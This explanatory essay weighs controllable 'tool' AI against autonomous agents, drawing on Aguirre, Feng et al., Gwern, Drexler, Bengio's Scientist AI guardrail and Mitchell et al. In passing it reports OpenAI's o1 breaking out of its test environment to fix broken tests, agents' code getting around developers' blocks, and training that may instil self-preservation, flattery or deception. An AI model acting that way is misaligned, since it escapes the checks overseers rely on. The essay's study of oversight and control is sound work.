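# Shifting research norms, regulation, investment and public opinion towards controllable AI

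## What is a controllable AI product, and how could outside pressure favour it?

A controllable AI product is an AI system that its users or operators can understand, direct, correct and stop. Some researchers and campaigners want developers to build such products rather than systems that act on their own across many domains. They cannot order a company to do this, so they try to influence the people it depends on: the researchers it hires, the regulators who set its rules, the investors who fund it, and the public, who buy its products and vote.

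An office task shows the difference between the two kinds of system. An analyst has to write a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes how several designs of the same software would handle this task. The software can browse the web, run code and write documents. In the most cautious design, the analyst does the planning. The assistant suggests search queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a study when she clicks for a summary, and suggests code when she starts on a dataset. It acts on a suggestion only after she accepts it.

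In the least cautious design, she types her request and can then leave the agent to work. It draws up a plan, reads the literature, picks its own research questions, downloads data from government agencies, writes the analysis code and produces a polished report with charts. She can watch the activity log and shut the agent down, but she can't redirect it.

Either design might produce a good report, but the unattended agent has also decided which data to trust and which questions to ask, and the analyst learns of those choices only if she reads the log.

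### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Campaigners worry less about an agent that writes reports than about what could come after it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) offers a way to say where the danger begins. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. He objects to the usual definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "human-level AI", because people's abilities differ enormously and a system may beat everyone at arithmetic while lagging in creative problem-solving. He suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and considering autonomy, generality and intelligence separately.

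A system has strong autonomy in this sense if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, does not. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks that nobody specifically trained the system for, and some ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has strong generality, while AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does not. To have strong intelligence, a system must match human experts at the tasks it does best, which AlphaFold does and GPT-4 does not.

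In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that only people combined autonomy, generality and intelligence. By his count, MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play several games, has generality and intelligence. Autonomy was lagging in AI systems, but the big companies were already spending heavily to add it. He fears a system with all three properties because it could replace a person outright, and because he thinks nobody could control one that far exceeded its makers.

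Aguirre uses the term tool AI for systems that fall short of that combination. The term usually means AI built to help a person with a task and kept low in autonomy, generality or both, so that people keep the decisions. His definition is a little wider because it also includes systems that are merely not very intelligent. *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, lists the least troubling cases, which each have mainly one of the three properties: an auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is superb at Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and need much more care. Aguirre does not call tools safe. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger, and a chainsaw can still maim its owner.

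### Five roles for the user

Aguirre sorts systems into strong and weak. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy more finely, by the role that remains for the user. Their five levels look like this when applied to the analyst's report:

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The analyst plans and works; the assistant suggests and summarises | Accept or ignore every suggestion |
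| 2 | Collaborator | They edit one plan and split the tasks between them | Take over any task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for her advice on sources and direction | Pause it, comment, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approve or refuse at those points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the log, use an emergency off-switch |

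The cautious assistant is at level 1 and the unattended agent is at level 5. If the agent stopped to ask for a login, it would be at level 4. Among real products, Feng and colleagues describe Microsoft Copilot as typical of level 1 and place OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, at level 2.

Feng and colleagues hold the model and its tools constant across all five rows because they treat autonomy as a developer's decision, separate from how capable the system is. The campaigners' strategy relies heavily on this point. A very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before each action. If they are right, a company could give people more control without making its model less capable, and outsiders could realistically ask for that. But the five designs are sketches. Feng and colleagues did not build them and measure how much speed or quality a user gives up at level 1, which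 is the loss a company would weigh.

Aguirre's test is stricter in that he counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it act alone, whatever its current settings. A level 1 assistant running on a powerful general model might satisfy Feng and colleagues but fail Aguirre's test, because a software update could turn it into a level 5 agent overnight. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that couldn't easily be made autonomous.

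### Control and obedience

Controllability is different from low autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse. The level 5 agent acts entirely alone, but it has an off-switch, so its user keeps at least one kind of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted a five-step scale of human control over weapon systems that includes a similar arrangement. At the fourth step, a program selects and attacks targets, but a human supervisor can override it and abort. Aguirre would not allow anyone to deploy a full AGI without a kill-switch that nobody can remove.

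Stopping a system is only part of controlling it. A user who can only stop the system cannot correct a bad choice of dataset, and stopping it helps only if she notices the problem in time.

The opposite failure is a system that constantly asks permission and still escapes control. Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will approve whatever appears on the screen. They also point out that a level 4 agent that needs only one click to complete a risky task is about as dangerous as a level 5 agent. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), meaningful control also requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions, since otherwise they cannot intervene effectively. An analyst who accepts code she cannot read has the final say in name only. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* requires both "authority and capacity" to override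 AI systems, and capacity is the harder requirement to meet.

Aguirre sets an even higher bar for any system that acts with some independence. He wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof that the software has a given property, such as that a human can shut it down. In 2025 he acknowledged that such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties, though he expected AI to extend them.

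A product that met all of these conditions could still do great harm, because its user might want harm. Aguirre separates whom a system serves from how independently it acts. An obedient system follows its user, while what he calls a "sovereign" one follows its own goals and constraints, ideally for the common good. Today a rich person who wanted chemical weapons would have to persuade a team of chemists to make them, and most chemists would refuse. A capable and perfectly obedient tool would remove that obstacle. Aguirre's remedy is to limit who can access such tools and what developers release to the public, which has little to do with autonomy.

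*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it is relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level. For example, an analyst may control her AI assistant while her employer has no idea what it does with company data. The paper also allows that people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems involved. People can lose that control to AI far weaker than superintelligence. This gives campaigners reason to care about ordinary products now, but a product that its customers can fully control doesn't prove that the public has any control.

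### From Karnofsky to "A Better Path for AI"

The phrase "tool AI" entered the debate in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared superintelligent machines. Karnofsky thought the group had overlooked a safer design. His model was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. He argued that a far more powerful system could likewise calculate which action would best serve a goal and explain the result, without carrying out the action as an agent would. His argument was about engineering, and he didn't propose laws or a campaign.

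Aguirre's 2025 essay turned the idea into a political programme. He wants governments to block full AGI and superintelligence through limits on computing power, heavier liability and licensing, while leaving room for a large industry in AI tools. He borrows from earlier designs, including Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", which proposes that several limited components could together do what a single AGI would do, in a form that people can monitor. Aguirre concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost", but he thinks waiting keeps the option of building AGI later, whereas rushing could destroy that option along with much else.

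Other organisations took up the idea. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, published "Tool AI Pathway", a scenario of a future with powerful AI systems of limited agency. "Tool AI Pathway" drew on interviews with experts from universities, AI companies and campaign groups, including Aguirre, and reported that nearly all preferred such a future, at least for the near term. The project chose whom to interview, which weakens this as evidence of support. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the organisers added that people had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted differently to a permanent one. A commenter had surveyed the forum's users and found one vote out of 39 for banning AI agents, though the question implied a permanent ban.

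In May 2026 FLI launched Aguirre's essay series "A Better Path for AI". According to FLI's newsletter *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, Aguirre argues in the series for powerful tools that augment people and against the race to replace them. The change from 2025 is mostly in breadth. FLI's podcast about the series, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, covers races for users' attention and emotional attachment as well as races to automate work and reach superintelligence. The broader scope is probably meant to reach the new audiences the campaign needs, such as parents who have never heard of AGI but may well have a view on chatbots that children grow attached to.

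### How pressure could reach a developer

The strategy depends on an audience changing its view of autonomous systems, which changes the developer's incentives and then its decisions. Aguirre's version starts with the public. He writes that political and social will is missing, and he expects it to come from people realising what AI development is leading to. Governments would then act, and he hopes that companies facing liability would choose not to build the most dangerous systems.

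Any link can fail. As an illustration, an imaginary company called Larkfield sells the level 5 office agent and plans a successor that will run a whole accounts department unattended.

Larkfield needs engineers who know how to train agents, and there are not many. If researchers came to agree that unattended systems require a special justification, some of those engineers would turn the job down and others would ask awkward questions inside the company. Larkfield would then hire more slowly and pay higher salaries. This works only if the people who refuse are hard to replace. Even if nine engineers in ten followed the norm, it would have little effect if the tenth was good enough and available.

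Regulators don't need to persuade Larkfield's directors. Once a law requires human approval for certain actions, the company must comply, leave the market or risk a penalty. Regulation is most likely to fail earlier, at the stage of getting a law in place. Aguirre counts about three and a half years from when the European Union's AI Act was proposed to when it took effect, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time. Enforcement can also fail if the rule is vague or the company trains its models elsewhere.

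Investors who expect unattended agents to lead to lawsuits may demand a higher return, require safeguards as a condition of funding, or fund a rival that sells controllable tools. Aguirre thinks venture capitalists have a selfish reason to favour controllable tools, because the owners of an AGI would eventually absorb the start-ups in their portfolios. But investors can just as easily push the other way, since a product that replaces the analyst may be worth far more to them than one that saves her an hour a day.

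Customers can put pressure on Larkfield by cancelling their subscriptions, which immediately reduces its revenue. Voters have less direct influence because they must act through politicians, who have many other concerns. People also don't always buy in line with their opinions. The same person may tell a pollster that humans must stay in control and then buy the unattended agent because it gives her the afternoon off.

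All four involve reputational pressure, which is the threat or fact of losing standing with customers, staff, investors, officials or peers. It needs no new law or vote, which makes it attractive to small campaign groups. Its effect depends on whether the company expects the loss of standing to harm it.

### Three degrees of response

Developers can respond to pressure in several ways, some of which cost much more than others. In a *disclosure change*, the company publishes more information. After a critical newspaper article, for example, Larkfield might publish a list of the actions its agent takes without asking, but leave the agent itself unchanged.

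A *product change* alters what customers use. Larkfield might set the agent to ask before it sends an email or spends money, and add a button that pauses it mid-task, while still going ahead with the accounts-department project.

In a *change of course*, the company sets out to build a different kind of system. Larkfield would cancel the unattended department, move the engineers and the computing budget to tools for accountants, and tell its investors that it had done so. Only this one of the three affects the systems Aguirre most fears, and it is by far the most expensive.

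A company that makes one of these changes may not make the next. It can publish at length without changing its plans, and critics call it safety-washing if the publicity makes the company look safer than its conduct warrants. Product changes can also mislead, such as when a company's office product asks permission for everything while the company is training a far more autonomous model.

Outsiders can read a disclosure, but that doesn't tell them whether it is true. For product changes, Feng and colleagues propose a useful test. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. Running the test before and after a campaign would show whether Larkfield's agent had moved from level 5 to level 4. A change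 of course is harder to see from outside because it shows up in budgets, hiring, training runs and cancelled projects, most of which companies keep private.

Even a real change may have nothing to do with the campaign that preceded it. Aguirre's essay describes two developments that could easily be mistaken for results of pressure but were not. Until early 2025 most general AI systems behaved like assistants and seldom acted alone, as campaigners would wish. Aguirre says this was largely because the systems were not good enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions. He also notes a trend towards smaller, more specialised models, which fits the tool AI programme, and attributes it to the high cost of running large ones.

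A convincing case that outside pressure led Larkfield to add the approval step would first show that the company had not already scheduled it when the criticism began. The case is stronger if the step closely matches what critics asked for, and if similar companies that escaped the criticism did not add one. Records from the time are better evidence still, such as minutes in which directors discuss lost contracts or resignations and then choose the safer design. Later statements deserve less weight, because a company may prefer to credit its own principles and a campaign group will want to credit itself. The case also needs to rule out other explanations, such as that the agent had been deleting customers' files and Larkfield would have added the step anyway. If the company quietly drops the step a year later, after press attention has faded, pressure may well have caused the change but did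 not make it last.

Some pressure works without leaving any trace. If Larkfield's directors drop the accounts-department plan before announcing it because they fear bad publicity, no outsider will count that as a success. Campaigners also have an incentive to publicise the changes they can claim credit for. The public record is therefore likely to omit some real effects and include some false ones, and there is no reason to think these errors cancel out.

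## Why do developers build autonomous systems, and what would pressure have to overcome?

Campaigners for controllable AI are asking companies to give up autonomy that many customers want. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky's Google Maps proposal, the essayist Gwern predicts that tools, which leave decisions to people, will lose to agents for two reasons. Agents are worth more because nobody has to wait for a human, and they learn better because they can choose their own actions and data. If both claims are true, a company that switches to tools loses revenue now and falls behind technically later.

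### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time a process takes, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading. If human oversight takes half the time of each decision, a trading firm can at most double its speed, however good its software becomes.

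The same arithmetic applies to office work, which is slower. Suppose the software needs eight hours to draft the analyst's report and she needs two hours to check it. Removing her check saves a fifth of the time. If a better model writes the draft in ten minutes, her two hours are almost the whole job, and removing her check makes the process 13 times faster. The commercial reward for autonomy therefore grows as models improve, even if her work doesn't change.

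The analyst's two hours might still be worth paying for if she catches mistakes. Gwern thinks this benefit shrinks too, and points to "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result at the end of every game. An employer might not learn for months that a report relied on the wrong dataset, so it is harder to tell when the analyst has stopped being useful.

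Gwern also argues that people want results and only tolerate advice. A driver using Google Maps, for example, would rather be at the destination than have directions to it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects buyers to prefer them "unless they're considerably worse". Campaigners have to work within that exception, by making autonomy more expensive or making its existing defects matter more to buyers.

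### Does acting make a system smarter?

A less familiar, technical argument is that a system that chooses its own examples can learn from fewer of them than one given a fixed dataset. Suppose a system must find the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs roughly 1,000 tests if they are chosen at random, but only about ten if it can choose each test to halve the remaining range. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind for simple problems. The gains are smaller on messier problems, though adaptive experiments can still beat simple fixed designs by 50% or more.

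AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the essay's best-known example. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which took it to professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, because it could explore positions that no human game had reached. Gwern also argues that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

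However, most of the choices in these examples happen during training, and a developer can separate how a system learns from what it may do for a customer. Even Aguirre counts AlphaGo among the least troubling systems. A company could let a model choose its own data and experiments in the laboratory, then sell it as an assistant that needs approval for every action. The technical argument for autonomy is stronger for skills that a system can learn only by doing the real job, such as running an accounts department, because each approval step also slows the rate at which it gains experience.

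Another possibility is that developers can't separate capability from autonomy. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on superintelligence, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. For example, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. This shows that a system can take initiative without being asked. It doesn't show that every capable system must do so, but it suggests that a promise to sell only tools may be hard to keep.

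### What agents do in 2026

Developers have largely behaved as Gwern predicted. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research underlies much of modern AI, said in early 2025 that companies were investing heavily in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck". A year later, he thought agents' capabilities had since grown exponentially (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*).

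AI companies may keep some of their most valuable agents for their own use, and customers can't boycott a product that is never sold. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) expect that competition could drive developers to hand most of their software research to agents. By their definition, this has happened once a developer would lose more by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), the leading companies were trying by May 2026 to get their models to design the next generation as soon as possible.

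Developers are also building agents for science, where supporters of tool AI expect some of its greatest benefits. In March 2026 *Nature* published research on The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper on its own. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) reports that one of the system's manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of a 2025 machine-learning conference. A single workshop paper is weak evidence that laboratories would choose such a system over a good research assistant.

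Sales of "agents" would be a poor test of Gwern's prediction, because sellers use the word for very different products. OpenAI's Operator, for instance, is only at level 2 of Feng and colleagues' five levels. Sales figures also combine customers who supervise an agent all day with those who have stopped watching it. A better test would measure how many tasks customers hand over completely, how often they leave approval steps switched on, and whether they turn them off as they gain experience.

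### Drexler's alternative: many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the contest between tools and agents rests on a mistaken picture of AI. In his model, "comprehensive AI services", general intelligence is the ability to develop new services as people need them. A translation service, for example, could know a great deal about the world and surpass every human translator, yet do nothing except translate. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that an all-purpose agent has "no compelling value" beyond what a collection of such services could provide. Drexler accepts that people will build agents, and in a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described them as useful products but not central ones.

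In his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, several AI systems propose competing plans, others criticise them, and humans choose. Specialised systems then carry out tasks with a fixed scope and budget while monitors look for problems. This is a partial answer to Amdahl's law, because people spend time on a few large decisions instead of approving every step. Drexler also thinks effective human oversight of design work adds value, since it helps clients get what they want.

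Drexler believes that AI has been moving towards systems made of many components, and that these are now dominant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits him in Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services. But a system with many components can still run unattended. The Vector Institute describes The AI Scientist as existing models orchestrated into an entirely autonomous system. Drexler's structure creates places where a human could make decisions, but the seller still has to want a human in that role.

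*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, finds that Drexler says too little about when people would still want agents. Gwern's essay suggests one case, an investor who wants a machine that produces money and has no interest in excellent advice.

### Bengio's alternative: a predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", whose central model would learn to explain and predict events without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and support research into safer ways of building more powerful AI.

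Today's language models first learn to imitate human writing and then learn to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio thinks the first stage can pass on human drives, such as self-preservation, and the second can reward flattery or deception. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), published by LawZero, the non-profit he founded, describes two changes. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people say without adopting it. Training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

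Such a predictor could act as a guardrail. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to cause harm, and other software blocks it if the risk is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the limit in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. If installing the patch raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 5%, the log-odds rise by about 1.7. The guardrail would block the patch if its threshold were 1 but allow it if the threshold were 2. A company losing customers to a faster rival has a reason to set a high threshold.

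The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require many false predictions that fit together. Such patterns should be rare among possible predictors, and the training doesn't directly encourage them. The proof doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes, or larger agents built on it. The paper also states what the labelling of the training data must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for achieving it.

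LawZero has also run experiments on existing open models, including one on whether they can detect interference with their internal activity, but it is still some way from a working Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. Until then, nobody can compare its price or performance with a commercial agent's.

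Before September 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. That month, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for it (LawZero, 2026), and the German minister presented its approach as an alternative to potentially uncontrollable agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a true frontier-scale model would take billions.

In the same interview he conceded much of the commercial argument. He said that people are demanding and building agents, so he is now extending the design to produce one. The system would use its predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal while remaining safe, and then act on those estimates. If this works, it could make autonomous products much safer. But it would not necessarily leave more decisions with people, and cautious buyers might even trust agents with more if the guardrail is reliable.

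### Who gains from tools?

Aguirre replies that tools can deliver nearly all the benefits people hope to get from AGI, so "we may lose surprisingly little". He points out that nuclear physics already has physicists, who need better tools more than they need a replacement. He also notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Workers have a reason to agree with him. In economic modelling he cites by Anton Korinek and collaborators, automating parts of jobs raises productivity and wages up to a point, but wages collapse once AI replaces people outright.

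Aguirre's examples make it plausible that tools could do a great deal, but they don't show how much society would give up by relying on them, or that developers would do equally well. He describes the companies' prize as a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, which they would get by replacing human labour. A tool that helps biologists cure a disease might give the public most of what it wants but earn its developer a small fraction of that revenue.

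Buyers who need reliable results could close some of the gap. Suppose it costs $120 to have the analyst check a report, and a serious error costs her employer $5,000. If she catches every error, checking saves money when more than 2.4% of the agent's reports are seriously wrong. If she catches only half, the threshold is 4.8%. An employer with an unreliable agent therefore has a selfish reason to keep her involved.

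That reason disappears once the agent becomes reliable enough. Buyers who demand reliability may therefore be campaigners' allies only while agents perform badly. The employer also doesn't count harm to people who are neither its customers nor its staff, which is most of what worries Aguirre and Bengio.

### Two firms and a reputational cost

A simple example with invented numbers shows how large the pressure would have to be. Two firms each sell either a controllable product (C) or an autonomous one (A). The table gives one firm's earnings, and the other firm faces the same choice.

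| The firm sells | Its rival sells C | Its rival sells A |
|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 3 |
| A | 12 | 6 |

Each firm earns more by selling an autonomous product, whatever its rival does. It earns 12 rather than 8 if the rival sells a controllable product, and 6 rather than 3 if the rival sells an autonomous one. Both firms therefore sell autonomous products and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had sold controllable ones. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The directors of both firms might prefer a world of controllable products and still sell autonomous ones. A voluntary promise doesn't remove the temptation to earn 12, and some developers have weakened their pledges to pause.

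Suppose that campaigners reduce what each firm earns from A by 5, through lost customers, staff and goodwill. If its rival sells C, a firm now earns 7 from A and 8 from C. If its rival sells A, it earns 1 from A and 3 from C. Both firms switch to C, and both end up better off than before the campaign. Any loss above 4 has this effect, because before the campaign a firm could gain at most 4 by choosing A over C. If the loss were between 3 and 4, only one firm would switch.

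The result is very different if only one firm bears the cost of 5. The other firm still earns more with A, whatever its rival does. The exposed firm earns 1 if it stays with A and 3 if it switches to C, so it switches. The campaigners have then changed one company's product, but they have also doubled the earnings of the company they failed to reach, from 6 to 12.

Making C more profitable works as well as making A less so. An extra 4 or more for every firm that sells C would close the gap, whether from a subsidy, a better product or loyal customers. Public funding for LawZero is an early attempt to improve the alternative. Bengio and colleagues also hope governments will agree on limits more easily if a safer system can provide many of the same benefits.

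Real companies also have reasons besides money not to switch. Bengio told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. A company that thinks this way would see its fall from 6 to 3 as a loss for safety too. Bengio also blames motivated thinking, in which people avoid ideas that threaten their view of themselves, and says he did this in his own research.

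Companies that are keeping up with their rivals may also be reluctant to try a different design. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a company already losing might have more reason to bet on Scientist AI, because it could leap ahead if the bet succeeded. Bengio called this plausible, though neither named such a company.

### Developers that pressure doesn't reach

The exposed firm in the example is like a company with a famous brand, millions of subscribers and employees who read its critics. Its rival might be a foreign developer whose customers and staff never hear of the campaign, or a group that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users of those models have no subscription to cancel, and the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

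Open weights also blur the difference between C and A. Aguirre expects that people will be able to remove the safety measures built into models released for general modification. Bengio and colleagues explain that even a Scientist AI could become an agent if someone repeatedly asked it what to do to achieve a goal, carried out the answer and told it what happened. A company that released the weights of a controllable product might therefore supply the main component of somebody else's autonomous system.

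How much business moves to the less exposed developer depends on how good a substitute it offers. The rival in the example earns 12 because customers can easily switch to it. If its model were a year behind, or if hospitals and banks didn't trust it, some customers would stay with the controllable product. The exposed firm may also have been leading the technology's development, in which case its change of course could slow its imitators. Displacement is a serious objection to pressure on a single company, but the customers that company loses won't necessarily all go to another developer.

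Binding rules can constrain a firm that doesn't care about its reputation, because they can apply to every developer that sells in a market, wherever it is based. Aguirre would also enforce limits through the supply of specialised AI chips. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so governments could use them to track and cap the computing power available to developers. He admits such caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. They would also do little about capable models that people have already downloaded.

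Shared norms might apply across borders where laws do not. Clymer and colleagues include researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University, Tsinghua University, and American and Canadian institutions. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they recommended four minimum safeguards for AI research done by agents. For example, developers should be able to detect agents that misuse the company's computing power, and should quickly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks. The recommendations show that researchers in rival countries can agree on common standards. But the safeguards are not binding on companies, and they still allow agents to do most of the research. In the two-firm example, the safeguards would make A less dangerous without making C the better choice.

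Governments face a similar problem when they see AI as a source of military or economic advantage. A state that expects its rival to build autonomous systems has little reason to restrain its own companies. Bengio's proposal, as he described it to 80,000 Hours, is a coalition of countries, at first democratic ones, that would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others. He also wants research into how states that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, could verify an agreement. Without verification, each state would have to risk the worse outcome, the 3, in the hope of the better one, the 8.

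## Can researchers make full autonomy something that must be justified?

Researchers can change what they expect of one another without waiting for a law or treaty. A research norm is a shared expectation about what work is acceptable. It often begins with a position paper, which defends an opinion and need not report experiments. If the opinion spreads, a peer reviewer may ask why the agent in a submitted paper ran unsupervised, a conference may add the question to its submission form, or a funder may make human approval a condition of a grant. Laboratories may stop hiring people who ignore the expectation, and colleagues may refuse to work with them.

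These penalties vary a lot in strength. An author who gets a hostile review can send the paper to another conference, but one who loses a grant may have to end the project. Most of them affect only people who need publications, grants or academic partners. Larkfield, the imaginary company that sells an unattended office agent, needs none of these, but it does need researchers, so a norm would hurt it most in hiring.

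Campaigners want a norm that puts the burden of proof on developers who remove the human from a process, requiring them to explain why that is safe. At present, developers who keep a human involved have to explain the extra cost.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and ask developers not to build such agents at all. The four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They grade agents by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model decides. Applied to the analyst's report-writing software, their scale looks like this:

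| Level | What the model decides | Example in the analyst's software |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises a study and displays the summary |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths to take | It sends her question to the search module or the statistics module |
| Tool call | Which prepared tool to run, and with what inputs | It picks the inflation database and fills in the dates |
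| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | It searches and calculates until it judges the report finished |
| Fully autonomous agent | What code to create and run | It writes and runs a new program to collect data from a site nobody had planned for |

Feng and colleagues grade the role left to the user, so the two scales can rate the same agent differently. For example, an agent that runs all night with nobody watching, but only with tools its developers wrote, is at the top of Feng's scale and one step below the top of this one.

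To find out what is at stake at each level, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how the benefits and risks for each change as autonomy rises. They concluded that both grow for some values, such as efficiency, and that the risks grow for privacy, safety and security.

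Errors can become harder to trace as AI systems gain autonomy. If a simple processor gets a figure wrong, an analyst can check the sentence. A tool-calling system may query the wrong database. A multi-step agent may make the same mistake and then build five more steps on the result, so the analyst can no longer easily see where the report went wrong.

Security changes most sharply at the last step of the scale. On the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, the agent writes its own code and may get around the block in a way they did not foresee.

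Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and the error came to light only because people compared separate warning systems.

The analysis rests on the authors' judgement, since they did not measure harm at any of the five levels. In their appendix, they also credit full autonomy with "maximum possible automation" and possible breakthroughs on climate problems, which is hard to reconcile with "no clear benefit". A more defensible conclusion would be that these benefits are too speculative to justify the risks.

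### What counts as fully autonomous?

Researchers can enforce a norm only if they can recognise a violation, but opponents of full autonomy define it in different ways. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Its scale has two lower levels, one for systems that pursue objectives people set and one for systems that also adapt to changes around them. Larkfield's agent pursues the customer's objective, so it could write and run new code all day without reaching the top level.

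According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Yet coding agents, which write and execute programs, are among the most popular AI products. By one estimate, close to 30% of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub had adopted them in early 2026, including 76% of new projects. These agents break the norm proposed by Mitchell and colleagues only if their code goes "beyond predefined constraints", a qualification in the group's definition. A coding agent may comply when confined to a sealed test environment but break the norm when given access to a company's live servers. Mitchell and colleagues do not say how tight the constraints have to be.

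The definition of full autonomy affects how hard the norm would be to establish. Researchers can easily agree not to build something that doesn't exist, but that agreement changes little. A norm against agents that write code would have a much larger effect, but it would be harder to establish because thousands of the people who would have to enforce it use such agents every day.

### Does risk have to rise with autonomy?

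Mitchell and colleagues respond to one group of critics, who support full autonomy. Some of them think it would help scientists understand human intelligence or compensate for human irrationality. Others think artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by nature, and could help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control of any such system. This reply depends on the assumption that human control makes the system safer.

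Human review usually reduces errors, but not always. Suppose an agent makes *e* serious errors in every thousand actions. A human reviewer catches a share *c* of them but introduces *h* new ones, for instance by overruling correct steps. That leaves *e*(1 − *c*) + *h* errors, so review helps only if *ec* is greater than *h*. If the agent makes ten errors, a reviewer who catches 80% and adds one leaves three. If fatigue cuts the catch rate to 5%, 10.5 remain, which is slightly worse than no review. Review also makes things worse if the reviewer still catches 80% and adds one error but the agent improves to one error per thousand actions, because 1.2 then remain.

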